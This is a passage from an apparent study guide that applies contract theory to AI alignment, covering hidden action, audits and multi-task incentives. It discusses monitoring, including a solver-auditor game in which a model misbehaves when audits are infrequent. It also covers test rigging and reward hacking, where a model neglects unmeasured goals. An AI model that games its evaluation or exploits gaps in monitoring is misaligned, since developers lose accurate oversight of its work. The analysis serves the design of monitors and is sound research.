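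Agents in a team can free ride on each other's effort. Dütting and colleagues show that an agent whose effort costs c and raises the chance of success by m needs a share of at least c/m of the reward, because it works only if the extra pay it expects covers the cost of its effort. Suppose success is worth 1, one agent alone succeeds with probability 0.6, two together succeed with probability 0.8, and effort costs each agent 0.1. A single agent needs a sixth of the reward, which leaves the principal with 0.5 on average. If both work, each adds only 0.2 to the probability of success and needs half the reward, so the principal keeps nothing. The principal therefore hires one agent, although the first best is for both to work. In larger teams, finding the best set of agents is computationally hard even when their contributions add up, but good approximations exist.

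Feldman leaves out agents with several principals, an unfortunate gap for alignment researchers because an AI system often answers to both a developer and a user.

### What 16 pages leave out

The 2026 introduction also shows what a reader misses by choosing a short text. It assumes that the agent is risk-neutral, that the principal never asks the agent about its type, and that contracts specify a payment for every outcome, so it does not cover the insurance trade-off, screening or incomplete contracts.

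The insurance trade-off arises when the agent dislikes risk. Pay that varies with results gives the agent a reason to work but also exposes it to luck, so it will want compensation for the risk. In a useful example from Stole, high effort leads to a poor, middling or good result with probabilities 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, while low effort leads to them with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1.

Suppose the agent's utility is the square root of its pay, high effort reduces that utility by 1, low effort doesn't reduce it, and the agent could get a utility of 2 elsewhere. A principal who could observe effort would pay a flat 9 for high effort, since √9 − 1 = 2. If effort is hidden, the agent would accept the flat 9 and choose low effort.

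The cheapest contract that makes the agent work gives it, after each outcome, a utility of

3 + k(p − q)/p,

where p and q are the probabilities of that outcome under high and low effort. The fraction equals −0.25 for a poor result, −3 for a middling one and 0.8 for a good one. The smallest k that makes high effort worthwhile is about 0.8. Squaring the utilities gives payments of about 7.8, 0.3 and 13.3, or 9.8 on average. The middling result pays least because it is the strongest evidence of low effort, under which it is four times as likely.

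Hidden effort thus costs the principal 0.8, but the agent's utility is 2 either way because the extra pay only compensates it for risk. In the 2026 introduction's example, where the agent has limited liability and is not risk-averse, the principal's loss goes to the agent as rent. That agent therefore has a reason to resist better monitoring, whereas the agent in Stole's model would lose nothing from it.

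Chapter 4 of Laffont and Martimort is the best place to learn this trade-off, and the first 16 pages of Stole's notes cover it for free. Researchers who work only on systems trained to maximise expected reward may seldom need it, since such systems are indifferent to risk in the reward itself. But the classic papers on hidden action assume a risk-averse agent and are hard to follow if you don't know the trade-off.

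Screening is probably the more serious gap, because an AI system's hidden capability is a type. To screen, the principal offers a menu of contracts designed so that each type picks the one meant for it. In the 2026 introduction, Dütting and colleagues mention contracts designed around private types only on the closing pages, with references. Agents in the section on learning do have types, but the principal posts one contract per round, meets an agent of random type and learns from the result. Chapter 2 of Laffont and Martimort covers screening. Chapter 6 of the 2024 monograph is a sensible next step, because its agent both reports its type and chooses its effort.

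No short text is a good substitute for a textbook on incomplete contracts. Stole's table of contents lists no section on them, and the monograph covers them in part of a chapter. Chapters 11 and 12 of Bolton and Dewatripont are the fullest treatment, and chapter 7 of Salanié is the quickest. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's paper on alignment as incomplete contracting will be easier to understand after reading either.

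Filling all three gaps takes less reading than the size of the textbooks suggests. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Microeconomic Theory IV* (2017) assigns only these parts of Bolton and Dewatripont:

- Hidden action: sections 4.1 to 4.5, 6.2, 8.1 and 12.4.2
- Screening: sections 2.1, 2.2 and 13.1.2
- Mechanism design: chapter 7
- Incomplete contracts and renegotiation: sections 10.3, 11.1 and 12.1 to 12.3

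### Lecture notes and economists' surveys

The same course has the best free set of materials for studying alone. MIT OpenCourseWare provides problem sets with solutions and four sets of slides, and uses Stole's notes as the lecture notes. The first half of the notes covers hidden action, including teams and multi-task incentives, and the second half covers screening and mechanism design.

Stole writes for economics students who are comfortable integrating by parts, and is unusually candid about the theory's weaknesses. He presents a popular proof that the first-order approach works, points out that its last line assumes the conclusion, and then gives a correct proof. He adds that the correct proof requires conditions so strong that few distributions satisfy them.

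He also offers a simpler proof of Bengt Holmström's theorem on partnerships. If partners always divide exactly what they produce, no way of dividing it can make all of them work as hard as they should, because each bears the full burden of their own extra effort but they cannot all receive its full benefit. An outside principal can solve the problem by keeping the output whenever it falls short of the target. In this model, the principal is useful because it can take money out of the team, even if it never observes anyone's effort.

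For mechanism design, the easiest introduction is the scientific background to the 2007 Nobel Prize in economics. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences defines the equilibrium concepts in footnotes and proves the revelation principle in a paragraph. Suppose an agent of type t does best to send the message m(t) in some mechanism. We can replace that mechanism with one in which the agent reports its type and the corresponding message is sent automatically. Falsely reporting t′ then has the same result as sending m(t′) in the original mechanism, which was no better for the agent than sending m(t), so the agent does best to report its type truthfully.

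This proof does not rule out the agents settling on a different, worse equilibrium. The background also introduces implementation theory, which deals with that problem. Börgers omits this theory, so the 29 free pages are a useful supplement to his book.

The Academy also suggests that English villages agreed to drain marshes and enclose fields much earlier than French ones because French villages required unanimity. The theory predicts that voluntary agreement on a shared project becomes less likely as the group grows. The Academy says the voting rule may partly explain why English farming pulled ahead of French farming between 1600 and 1800.

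Three texts cover the 2016 prize, which went to Holmström and Oliver Hart. The Nobel Prize Committee's *Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström* (2016) is the full scientific background, at 49 pages. Klaus Schmidt's *Contributions of Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström to Contract Theory* is 23 pages long, and the popular version by the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2016) is six. The popular version is enough for someone who only wants to know why a manager paid for short-term cash flow may neglect the company's long-term health. It also explains that contract theory does not always give a definitive answer, because the best contract depends on the situation.

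Bergemann and Morris are much harder to read. They start from the economist Robert Wilson's complaint that game theorists assume too much common knowledge, meaning facts that everyone knows, knows that everyone else knows, and so on. Standard models treat each party's beliefs about the others as common knowledge, and some famous results depend on this assumption, including the result that first-price and second-price auctions bring in the same revenue on average. If each bidder also gets a noisy hint about the rival's valuation, that result fails, and neither format reliably earns more. At least the introduction is worth reading for researchers who design rules for several AI systems, since a designer will rarely know what the systems believe about one another.

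Carroll's 2019 review, *Robustness in Mechanism Design and Contracting*, is a better lead on actions that nobody foresaw. It is on the reading list of Dütting and Talgam-Cohen's 2019 tutorial, *Contract Theory: A New Frontier for AGT* (algorithmic game theory), which describes Carroll's max-min approach as arguably the most notable recent development in the economics of contracts. The tutorial's slides are free and require no background. Its reading list also includes lecture notes on contract theory by Steve Tadelis and Ilya Segal, and notes on hidden information by Bernard Caillaud and Benjamin Hermalin.

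### A map of the field

Novikov's survey is useful for finding out where an unfamiliar paper belongs. Novikov divides the last twenty years of mechanism design into nine strands, including robust design, information design, learning-based design, and mechanisms for language models and AI agents. He divides contract theory into six, including robust contracts, relational and incomplete contracts, contracts with many agents, and algorithmic contract theory. The survey is not suitable for learning the subject, because it states theorems without proofs for readers who already know game theory.

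The other tradition will be new to most Western readers. In 1969 Vladimir Burkov, at the Institute of Control Sciences in Moscow, began what he called the theory of active systems. It grew out of control engineering, and its typical problem was a governing body that plans and rewards its subordinates' work. At first, researchers in the two traditions did not cite each other, though they reached some of the same results. For example, Burkov's "fair play principle" corresponds to the revelation principle.

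Novikov rates how thoroughly each tradition has studied each class of problem. Those ratings need some caution, since he leads one of the schools he compares. He also discloses that he actively used large language models to collect and organise the material.

The traditions differ in how they model the principal's uncertainty, a difference that bears directly on AI safety. Western economists usually assume that the principal has a probability distribution over what it does not know and maximises its average payoff. Burkov's school historically assumed that the principal knows only the set of possibilities and maximises its worst-case payoff, which is much closer to the max-min design that Carroll later brought to contracts.

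The Russian literature also has two measures of how good a set of rules is. One assumes that an indifferent agent chooses what the principal prefers, and the other assumes that it chooses what the principal likes least. The best contract in the example with ordinary and careful work leaves the agent indifferent between the two, so the principal keeps 3.5 on the first measure and 2.5 on the second. Novikov notes that an arbitrarily small bonus closes the gap in problems like this one. Paying 3.01 instead of 3 for the top result makes careful work strictly better for the agent and costs the principal less than 0.01 on average.

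## Hidden action: paying for results and auditing behaviour

A principal who cannot see what an agent does can pay the agent for results or pay someone to check its behaviour. The textbooks cover payment at length and checking briefly, but researchers who build AI monitors need both.

### The finite model, solved

The hidden-action model of Dütting and colleagues allows any finite number of actions and outcomes. As before, action a costs the agent c(a), and the principal pays t(x) ≥ 0 after outcome x. Write p(x, a) for the probability that action a leads to outcome x. The earlier example then looks like this:

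| Action | Cost | Chance of 0 | Chance of 1 | Chance of 7 | Average reward | Reward minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idling | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary work | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 4 | 3 |
| Careful work | 2 | 0 | 1/6 | 5/6 | 6 | 4 |

Searching over all contracts at once is awkward, because the agent's choice jumps from one action to another as the payments change. The solution, one linear program per action, goes back to Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart in 1983. For action a, the program is

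minimise Σₓ p(x, a) t(x)

subject to Σₓ p(x, a) t(x) − c(a) ≥ Σₓ p(x, b) t(x) − c(b) for every other action b, and t(x) ≥ 0 for every x.

The program needs no participation constraint. Idling is free and payments are never negative, so the agent can always get at least zero.

For careful work, the comparison with ordinary work simplifies to t(7) − t(1) ≥ 3. With t(0) = 0, the comparison with idling becomes t(1) + 5t(7) ≥ 12. Any increase in t(1) forces t(7) up by the same amount, so the cheapest solution has t(1) = 0 and t(7) = 3. This also satisfies the comparison with idling, since 5 × 3 = 15 is more than 12. For ordinary work, a payment of 1 after either positive reward is enough, and idling needs no payment.

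| Action to induce | Smallest average payment | Principal keeps | Agent keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idling | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary work | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Careful work | 2.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 |

The principal picks the row that leaves it most, which is careful work under the contract (0, 0, 3).

A linear contract, which pays the agent a fixed share α of the reward, does slightly worse. The agent gets 4α − 1 from ordinary work and 6α − 2 from careful work, so it starts ordinary work at a share of 1/4 and switches to careful work at 1/2. The principal keeps 3/4 of 4 in the first case and 1/2 of 6 in the second. Both equal 3, the most the principal can keep under any linear contract. The half share pays 0.5 after a reward of 1 and 3.5 after a reward of 7. These payments differ by the required 3, but each is 0.5 higher than necessary.

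### The dual, and actions that no payment can induce

The dual of the linear program is

maximise Σ λ(b) (c(a) − c(b)), summing over the other actions b,

subject to Σ λ(b) (p(x, a) − p(x, b)) ≤ p(x, a) for every outcome x, and λ(b) ≥ 0.

Each λ(b) measures how much the agent's option of switching to action b costs the principal. When the principal wants careful work, the solution is λ = 2.5 for ordinary work and λ = 0 for idling. The dual's value is then 2.5 × (2 − 1) = 2.5, which equals the average payment found above and so proves that no cheaper contract exists. The multiplier of 2.5 also means that the principal must pay 2.5 more on average for every extra unit of effort that careful work takes over ordinary work.

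The earlier test for actions that no payment can induce, a cheaper mixture with the same outcomes, comes from Benjamin Hermalin and Michael Katz in 1991. In symbols, action a is out of reach exactly when there are weights γ(b) ≥ 0 on the other actions, adding up to 1, such that

Σ γ(b) p(x, b) = p(x, a) for every outcome x, and Σ γ(b) c(b) < c(a).

One direction has a one-line proof. If such weights exist, then under any contract the mixture gives the agent the same average pay as action *a* at a lower cost, so at least one action in the mixture is better for the agent than *a*. The other direction uses duality. If no payments satisfy the constraints, the dual objective is unbounded above, and rescaling the multipliers along which it grows so that they sum to one gives the weights.

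This condition does not involve rewards, so it also applies to payments based on a test score. Suppose the agent in the example can rig the test to show a 7 every time, at a cost of 2.4, which is more than careful work costs. An agent that does ordinary work a third of the time and rigs the test otherwise shows a 7 with probability 5/6, the same as a careful agent, but its average cost is 1.93, which is less than careful work costs. As a result, no payments make careful work the agent's best choice. For careful work to be better than ordinary work, t(7) must exceed t(1) by at least 3, but for it to be better than rigging, the difference must be at most 2.4. The option to cheat can therefore make it impossible to induce honest work, even when cheating costs more than honest work.

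### How fast a computer can find the best contract

Whether a strongly polynomial algorithm for the optimal contract exists is no longer an open question, though Novikov reports that the 2024 monograph by Dütting and colleagues lists it as one.

For decades, the known polynomial-time methods for linear programming were only weakly polynomial, meaning that the number of arithmetic operations can grow with the number of digits in the data (Huiberts, *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*). A strongly polynomial method uses a number of operations that depends only on how many variables and constraints there are. OpenAI released such a method on 24 November 2026. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) describes it along with other results.

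To find the optimal contract with n actions and m outcomes, the principal solves n linear programs, each with m payments and n − 1 incentive constraints, and compares the results. A strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming would therefore also find the optimal contract in strongly polynomial time, since running it n times is still strongly polynomial.

This result will change little in practice, because ordinary software already solves programs of this size quickly. It also does not reduce the exponential number of programs for an agent that can combine actions freely. But the monograph marks the question as open, so knowing the result could save a reader from working on a problem that has already been solved.

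### Two reasons why hidden action is costly

Chapter 4 of Laffont and Martimort uses a smaller model, in which the agent either works or doesn't and the project either succeeds or fails. Suppose work costs the agent 1 and raises the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.8. The agent works only if success pays at least 2.5 more than failure, because the 0.4 increase in the chance of success then adds at least 0.4 × 2.5 = 1 to expected pay, which covers the cost of work.

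If the agent is indifferent to risk and has money to lose, the principal can pay 1.5 after a success and charge 1 after a failure. The average payment is then 1, the same as with full information.

Limited liability rules out the charge, so the principal has to pay 2.5 after a success and nothing after a failure. The average payment is 2, which leaves the agent a rent of 1. In general, if work costs ψ and raises the chance of success from π₀ to π₁, the rent is π₀ψ/(π₁ − π₀). If the agent can lose up to some amount, its rent falls by that amount, but not below zero. In this example, the rent would fall to 0.5 if the agent had 0.5 to lose, and to zero if it had 1.

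The rent also changes which tasks the principal asks the agent to work on. Work is worth its cost if the principal values success at least 2.5 more than failure. Under limited liability, the principal asks for work only if the difference is at least 5. If the difference is between 2.5 and 5, the principal lets the agent stay idle rather than pay the rent.

Risk aversion is the other source of cost. Laffont and Martimort work through a case in which giving the agent a utility of u costs the principal u + ru²/2, where a larger r means a stronger dislike of risk. The extra cost of hidden effort is then r/2 times the variance of the agent's utility. In the example, utility must be 2.5 higher after success than after failure, which gives a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 × 2.5² = 1 and an extra cost of r/2. If work had half the effect, raising the chance of success only from 0.6 to 0.8, the utilities would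 have to differ by 5, and the extra cost would quadruple to 2r. Giving the agent something to lose would not reduce this cost.

### Which signals should affect pay

When there are several possible outcomes, the principal has to decide which to reward. Let p(x) be the probability of outcome x if the agent works and q(x) the probability if it does not. If the agent is risk-neutral, has limited liability and chooses between just two levels of effort, the best contract pays only after the outcome where p(x)/q(x) is largest, which is the strongest evidence of work. Laffont and Martimort compare the principal to an econometrician who infers effort from output, except that the contract itself affects the effort.

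A risk-averse agent's pay rises with (p(x) − q(x))/p(x), as in the earlier example from Stole, however much or little the principal values the outcome. With the quadratic cost above, the extra cost of hidden effort is rψ²/(2D), where

D = Σₓ (p(x) − q(x))²/p(x).

D is the chi-squared divergence between the two distributions. The easier it is to tell work from idleness from the outcomes, the less it costs to motivate work.

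Bengt Holmström's informativeness principle of 1979 extends this to other evidence, such as a reviewer's opinion or a log file. In Stole's version, a signal s is uninformative if the joint probability of the outcome x and s splits into two factors, one depending on x and the action, the other on x and s. In that case, s adds no information about the action beyond what x already provides. The theorem is that adding s to the contract improves it if and only if s is informative. Making pay depend on an uninformative signal only exposes the agent to more luck.

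Even weak evidence can be very valuable. Suppose a reviewer approves 60% of the time if the agent worked and 40% of the time if it did not, whether or not the project succeeded. In the example with success rates of 0.8 and 0.4, the review raises D from 1 to 4/3 and cuts the extra cost from 0.5r to 0.375r. Under limited liability, the principal pays 3.125 only when the project succeeds and the reviewer approves. The average payment falls from 2 to 1.5, which halves the agent's rent.

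The principle does not always hold under limited liability. If the reviewer looks only at failed projects, a principal with a risk-averse agent should still use the review, paying a little more for a failure when the agent appears to have worked. A principal facing limited liability gains nothing from the review, because it already pays zero after a failure, and even such a failure is weaker evidence of work than a success.

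Stole uses the principle to explain why insurance policies have deductibles. If a driver's care affects the chance of an accident but not the size of the damage, the size is no evidence of care and should not affect how much the driver pays. The best policy therefore covers everything above a fixed amount.

Paying for evidence of effort can also give an agent a reason to do damage. In an example from Laffont and Martimort, an idle agent has a two-thirds chance of producing a middling result and a one-sixth chance each of producing a bad or a good one, while a working agent is equally likely to produce any of the three. Bad and good results are equally strong evidence of work, so the best contract pays the same for both and nothing for a middling result. An agent that expected a middling result would then gain by turning it into a bad one. Pay that rises with output removes this incentive.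 The best contract has that form if better results are always stronger evidence of effort, a condition called the monotone likelihood ratio property. This condition is worth checking when designing a reward from likelihood ratios.

The theorem also assumes that the agent exerts only one kind of effort. When the agent has several tasks, paying for an informative signal about one of them can draw effort away from the rest.

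### Audits by a principal who keeps its word

James Mirrlees found in 1974 that a principal can get very close to the first best by paying a flat wage and imposing a severe penalty for extremely bad results. In Stole's account, the result follows a normal distribution centred on the agent's effort. Very low results are then such strong evidence of shirking that the principal can punish only those results, and a hard-working agent is almost never punished. The scheme requires unlimited penalties, so it can't be used when the agent has limited liability.

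Audits use the same idea of rare but severe penalties. Section 3.7 of Laffont and Martimort's draft (3.6 in print) adds audits to a hidden-information problem in which an agent reports whether its cost is low or high. In the earlier example with a cost per unit of 2 or 4, the low-cost agent earned a rent of 8. Now the principal can pay 5p² for an audit that reveals the true cost with probability p, and an agent caught lying loses 5.

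Only reports of a high cost are worth auditing, because no agent gains by pretending to have a low one. The audit makes lying less attractive, so the low-cost agent's rent falls to 8 − 5p. The principal balances that saving against the price of the audit and chooses p = 1/2, which leaves a rent of 5.5.

Nobody lies in this solution, so the principal never collects the penalty, and raising it would reduce the rent further at no cost. Laffont and Martimort call this the maximal punishment principle. If the law limits the penalty to what the liar would have gained, auditing also lets the principal order more from the high-cost agent.

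All of this depends on the principal being able to commit to auditing. Once every agent tells the truth, an audit wastes money, so the principal would rather skip it. But an agent that expects no audit will lie. Without commitment, the low-cost agent therefore sometimes lies and the principal sometimes audits, each at random. Laffont and Martimort left that game to their unpublished third volume, but they recommend a 1997 article on it by Fahad Khalil.

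### A solver and an auditor that both learn

Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, study a game of this kind for AI training. One model, the solver, answers a question, and another, the auditor, decides whether to send the answer for a check that uses extra resources. Training updates both models. The researchers start from Gary Becker's 1968 theory of crime, in which an offender weighs the gain from an offence against the chance and severity of punishment. They say a reward gives a model an incentive to do something only in the sense that training on the reward makes that behaviour more likely.

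Let a be the probability that the solver's answer is aligned and m the probability that the auditor checks it. A misaligned answer brings the solver an extra reward Ω, the temptation. Being caught costs it G, the gap between the reward for an answer that passes and the reward for one that fails a check. The solver's net gain from aligning is

mG − Ω.

The auditor earns a reward for catching a misaligned answer, pays a false-alarm cost for checking an aligned one, and pays a fixed cost for every check. Its net gain from auditing is

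(1 − a) × catch reward − a × false-alarm cost − audit cost.

As long as Ω is positive but smaller than G, and the catch reward exceeds the audit cost, no pair of definite choices is stable. If the solver always aligns, the auditor stops checking. The solver then misbehaves, the auditor starts checking again, and the solver goes back to aligning. An equilibrium has to be mixed, which requires each side to be indifferent between its two choices. Setting both gains to zero gives

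a = (catch reward − audit cost) / (catch reward + false-alarm cost), and m = Ω/G.

With a catch reward of 1, an audit cost of 0.2, a false-alarm cost of 0.6, a temptation of 0.3 and a penalty gap of 1, the solver aligns with probability 0.8/1.6 = 0.5 and the auditor checks with probability 0.3.

Tripling the penalty gap lowers auditing from 0.3 to 0.1 but leaves alignment at 0.5. The solver's own rewards do not appear in the formula for a, because the solver's behaviour has to keep the auditor indifferent. With less auditing, the share of answers that are misaligned and unchecked rises from 0.5 × 0.7 = 35% to 0.5 × 0.9 = 45%. To get better behaviour from the solver, the developer has to change the auditor's rewards. Tripling the reward for a catch raises alignment to 2.8/3.6, or about 0.78.

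Laffont and Martimort reach the opposite conclusion about penalties because their principal can commit to an audit rate. If the developer fixes the rate at 0.31, slightly above Ω/G, the solver does best by aligning every time. With the penalty tripled, a rate of 0.11 is enough. Harsh penalties therefore save money on audits when the rate is fixed, but they weaken oversight when the auditor learns how often to check. This is probably the theory's most useful lesson for people who design monitors.

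Agarwal and colleagues let the auditor learn because a solver trained against a fixed monitor may find what the monitor misses. This concern is valid, but it mainly applies to how well the auditor checks. A developer could train the auditor to check better and still set the frequency of checks by a fixed rule, which would preserve the commitment.

Another weakness of the mixed equilibrium is that learning may not lead to it. If each probability moves in proportion to the gain from changing it, the two probabilities circle the equilibrium without settling. Agarwal and colleagues therefore propose changing the rewards throughout training to hold the models close to a state in which the solver aligns and the auditor rarely needs to check, even though that state is not an equilibrium.

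### The coding experiment

They tried this on Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct-7B, a small open model for programming. The solver either wrote Python code for a problem or abstained. The auditor saw the problem and the code, and either wrote one test meant to expose a bug or abstained. They ran the code against reference tests and gave each result a value: 1 for a correct answer that the auditor left alone, 0.5 for an error it caught, 0.1 for abstaining, −0.3 for a false alarm and −1 for an error it missed.

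These values express what the principal wants. The training rewards were separate, and an outer algorithm chose them from a library of eight reward tables. After each round, it measured how much value the trained pair produced on held-out problems, then picked the next table by Thompson sampling, which favours options that have done well but keeps trying uncertain ones. The main run had 80 rounds.

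The comparison covered three baselines with the same number of training steps. One trained the solver alone. The other two trained both models under fixed rewards, using either a simple correctness score ("fixed-binary") or the table from which the researchers derived the rest of the library ("fixed-default"). The hallucination rate is the share of all samples in which the solver submitted wrong code.

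| Method | Hallucination rate on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.619 |
| Solver trained alone | 0.622 |
| Fixed-binary rewards | 0.608 |
| Fixed-default rewards | 0.598 |
| Adaptive rewards | 0.286 |

Agarwal and colleagues report the fall from 0.598 to 0.286 as a 52% reduction. On 400 problems from LiveCodeBench, a separate programming benchmark, the rate was 0.84 with fixed-binary rewards and 0.5675 with adaptive rewards, a 32% reduction.

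Both figures should be read alongside the solver's abstention rate. A solver that refused every problem would have a hallucination rate of zero, and in a side experiment that rewarded abstention, the solver trained alone ended up refusing almost everything. On LiveCodeBench, the adaptive solver abstained much more than the others and solved fewer problems than the fixed-binary one. Judged by the principal's own values, the adaptive solver did worse there than the model before any training. It still abstained selectively, since the answers it submitted were correct more often than those of any other version. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the poor overall value to a balance between trying and abstaining that suited the training problems but not the new ones.

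Each method had only one training run. The published confidence intervals reflect variation between problems, so they don't show how much the results would vary between training runs. The gap on held-out problems is large enough that luck probably doesn't explain all of it, but a few more runs would be worth having. The experiment also compares adaptive rewards with fixed ones, so it doesn't test the prediction that a larger penalty reduces auditing and leaves alignment unchanged. Testing that prediction would be informative and take few resources.

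### What to read first, and which exercises to do

Laffont and Martimort's chapter 4 is the best place to start after the 2026 introduction. Sections 4.2 to 4.5 of the draft (4.1 to 4.4 in print) cover the two-outcome model, limited liability and risk aversion in 13 pages. Sections 4.6 and 4.7 add more outcomes and the informativeness principle in another eight. The applications in section 4.9 can wait, except for the two pages on sharecropping, which compare the best contract with a fixed share of the harvest.

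The free draft has some mistakes here that could take a careful reader an hour to sort out. In equation 4.27, the first version of the condition has μπ₁ where it should have μ(1 − π₁). Section 4.9.1 gives the benefit needed to justify effort as π₀ψ/(π₁ − π₀), whereas section 4.4 correctly gives it as π₁ψ/(π₁ − π₀). Section 4.8 has a heading but no text.

Salanié's chapter 5 is a good second reading because its standard model matches the linear programs above. Bolton and Dewatripont's chapter 4 is the one to use for continuous effort and the model with normally distributed results and linear pay, which many later papers assume. Stole's first ten pages have the cleanest proof of the informativeness principle.

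For auditing, the first five pages of Laffont and Martimort's section 3.7 are enough, but they require chapter 2. The auditing part of Salanié's chapter 3 is a shorter alternative. Neither fully prepares the reader for an auditor that cannot commit, so the equilibrium above is worth deriving by hand. All three books have chapters on repeated relationships, which a newcomer can postpone.

These four exercises cover the main ideas and need only pen and paper:

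1. In the three-action example, raise the cost of careful work. Find the cost above which the principal settles for ordinary work, and the cost above which it would do so with full information. (2.2 and 3.)
2. Take Laffont and Martimort's example with bad, middling and good results, let work cost 1, and assume limited liability and no risk aversion. Find the average payment and the rent. (2 and 1.)
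3. In Stole's example with three results, the cheapest contract for high effort costs 9.8 on average. Suppose the principal can no longer tell a poor result from a middling one, and find the new cost. (About 10.6.)
4. In the solver and auditor game, double the audit cost to 0.4. (Alignment falls to 0.375, and auditing stays at 0.3.)

The third is the most instructive because it calculates the cost of lost information. After these, the best practice is Bolton and Dewatripont's chapter 4 questions, starting with those answered in the solutions manual, and then the exercises at the end of Salanié's chapter 5.

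## Measured and unmeasured goals: multi-task incentives and incomplete contracts

In the hidden-action models covered so far, the agent chooses how hard to work but not how to divide effort among tasks. Most jobs have several parts, and a principal can usually measure only some of them. The multi-task problem is that incentives on measured tasks draw effort away from unmeasured ones. This is the part of contract theory closest to reward hacking, where a model earns a high score without doing what its developer wanted.

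### Teachers and test scores

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) sets out the standard model of multi-task incentives. Its main example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Critics preferred a fixed salary because they thought test-based pay would lead teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of whatever the test covered.

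The model shows how the critics could be right. Suppose a teacher willingly works eight hours a day for a fixed salary and finds every kind of teaching equally tiring. Pupils gain √(xy) from x hours on test material and y hours on everything else. The school asks for four hours of each, and the pupils gain 4. If the school then adds a bonus for test scores, however small, the teacher earns more by spending every hour on test material. Then y is zero and the pupils gain nothing. The best bonus is therefore zero, even if the test is accurate and the teacher responds strongly to pay.

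This case is extreme because the teacher can swap hours freely between the two activities, and because test material is useless by itself. In milder cases, some bonus is worthwhile. In general, incentives for one task should be weaker when competing tasks are harder to measure.

In the full model, the agent chooses a list of efforts t, which costs it C(t) and brings the principal B(t). The principal sees noisy signals with average values μ(t) and pays a fixed sum plus α per unit of signal, where α is a list with one rate for each signal. The principal chooses α and t to maximise

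B(t) − C(t) − ½ r αᵀΣα, where t maximises αᵀμ(t) − C(t).

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise and r measures how much the agent dislikes risk. The last term is the cost of making the agent's pay depend on luck. If the agent already shares the principal's goal, the principal can set α to zero and get the first best.

Besides setting pay, the principal can divide tasks between agents and restrict activities that compete with the job. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that the principal should give the easily measured tasks to one agent, with strong incentives, and the rest to another, with weak ones. A salesperson on commission can safely have more freedom during working hours than an official on a fixed wage, because the commission already directs the salesperson's attention to the job. For AI systems, the same reasoning suggests that developers should limit tools and side activities most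 tightly where they are least able to measure the results.

### When the score and the goal favour different work

A single measure can also misdirect effort if it responds to the wrong things. Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, showed that pay based on such a measure generally fails to reach the first best, even when the agent is risk-neutral.

Suppose a coding agent gets hard bugs and cosmetic fixes equally often and can tell which is which. On a hard bug, each unit of effort is worth 3 to the user and adds 1 to the agent's score. On a cosmetic fix, each unit is worth 1 and adds 3. Effort e costs the agent e²/2. The first best is an effort of 3 on bugs and 1 on cosmetic fixes, which gives an average surplus of 2.5 per task after the cost of effort. If the user can pay only for the score, the best rate is 0.6 per point. The agent then puts 0.6 into bugs and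 1.8 into cosmetic fixes, and the average surplus is 0.9, or 36% of the first best.

That 36% is the square of the correlation (calculated without subtracting the averages) between effort's effects on the score and its effects on the user's value. The correlation between the score itself and the user's value can be much higher, for example because easy requests may get high scores and satisfy users whatever the agent does. A reward model that ranks existing answers well can therefore still lead the agent to put effort into the wrong tasks.

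### Two tasks, both measured

Measuring every task does not remove the problem entirely. Laffont and Martimort study an agent with two tasks whose results the principal can see separately. If each task is a copy of the earlier project, work on it costs the agent 1 and raises its chance of success from 0.4 to 0.8. Under limited liability, the cheapest way to get work on both is then to pay only if both succeed.

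If working on both tasks costs the agent 2, the principal pays 2.67 on average. One task alone would take an average payment of 2, so the second adds only 0.67, because one bonus motivates both efforts. If the tasks compete for the agent's attention and working on both costs 4, the average payment rises to 6. The second task then adds 4, whereas a principal who could observe effort would pay only 3 more for it. Hidden action therefore gives the principal an extra reason to ask for only one task when the tasks compete strongly.

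Laffont and Martimort also consider a principal who sees only the total result of two tasks and cannot tell which one succeeded. With a risk-averse agent, the principal loses nothing from this if effort improves both tasks equally. If effort has more effect on one task, the agent tends to favour that task. For example, a retailer paid a share of profit may work on raising demand and ignore costs.

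### Reward hacking in the multi-task model

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies the multi-task model to AI training. Wang and Huang start from axioms they think no alignment researcher could deny: quality has several dimensions, evaluation covers only some of them, training changes behaviour, and the model has limited resources. They conclude that any optimised AI agent will put too little effort into the dimensions the evaluation misses, whatever the training method.

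Each dimension has a true weight w, which is its value to the developer. On measured dimensions, the evaluation adds a reward weight r. The trained model then behaves as if it maximised total quality with these weights:

- measured dimensions: λr + (1 − λ)w
- unmeasured dimensions: (1 − λ)w

The number λ is the alignment gap, the degree to which the evaluation rather than the developer's real goal drives behaviour. Wang and Huang propose estimating it by comparing how a model behaves with and without evaluation.

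Suppose there are two dimensions, one measured and one not. Both true weights and the reward weight are 1, effort e produces quality √e, and total effort is 1. The model puts effort x into the measured dimension and y into the unmeasured one. It maximises a√x + b√y with x + y = 1 by dividing effort in the ratio a² to b², where a is 1 and b is 1 − λ.

| Alignment gap λ | Measured effort | Unmeasured effort | Total quality | Loss |
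|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.41 | none |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.34 | 5% |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.09 | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 29% |

Small gaps do little damage because moving the first units of effort away from the unmeasured dimension lowers value only slightly. Even for a model that maximizes only its score, the loss is limited to 29% because quality cannot fall below zero.

### Is reward hacking inevitable?

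Wang and Huang's proof that some distortion always occurs is correct, but the conclusion depends heavily on the two weight formulas, which are an assumption separate from the axioms. The formulas multiply the weight on every dimension by 1 − λ, then add a reward for measured dimensions only. Training on measured behaviour therefore always makes unmeasured behaviour relatively less important.

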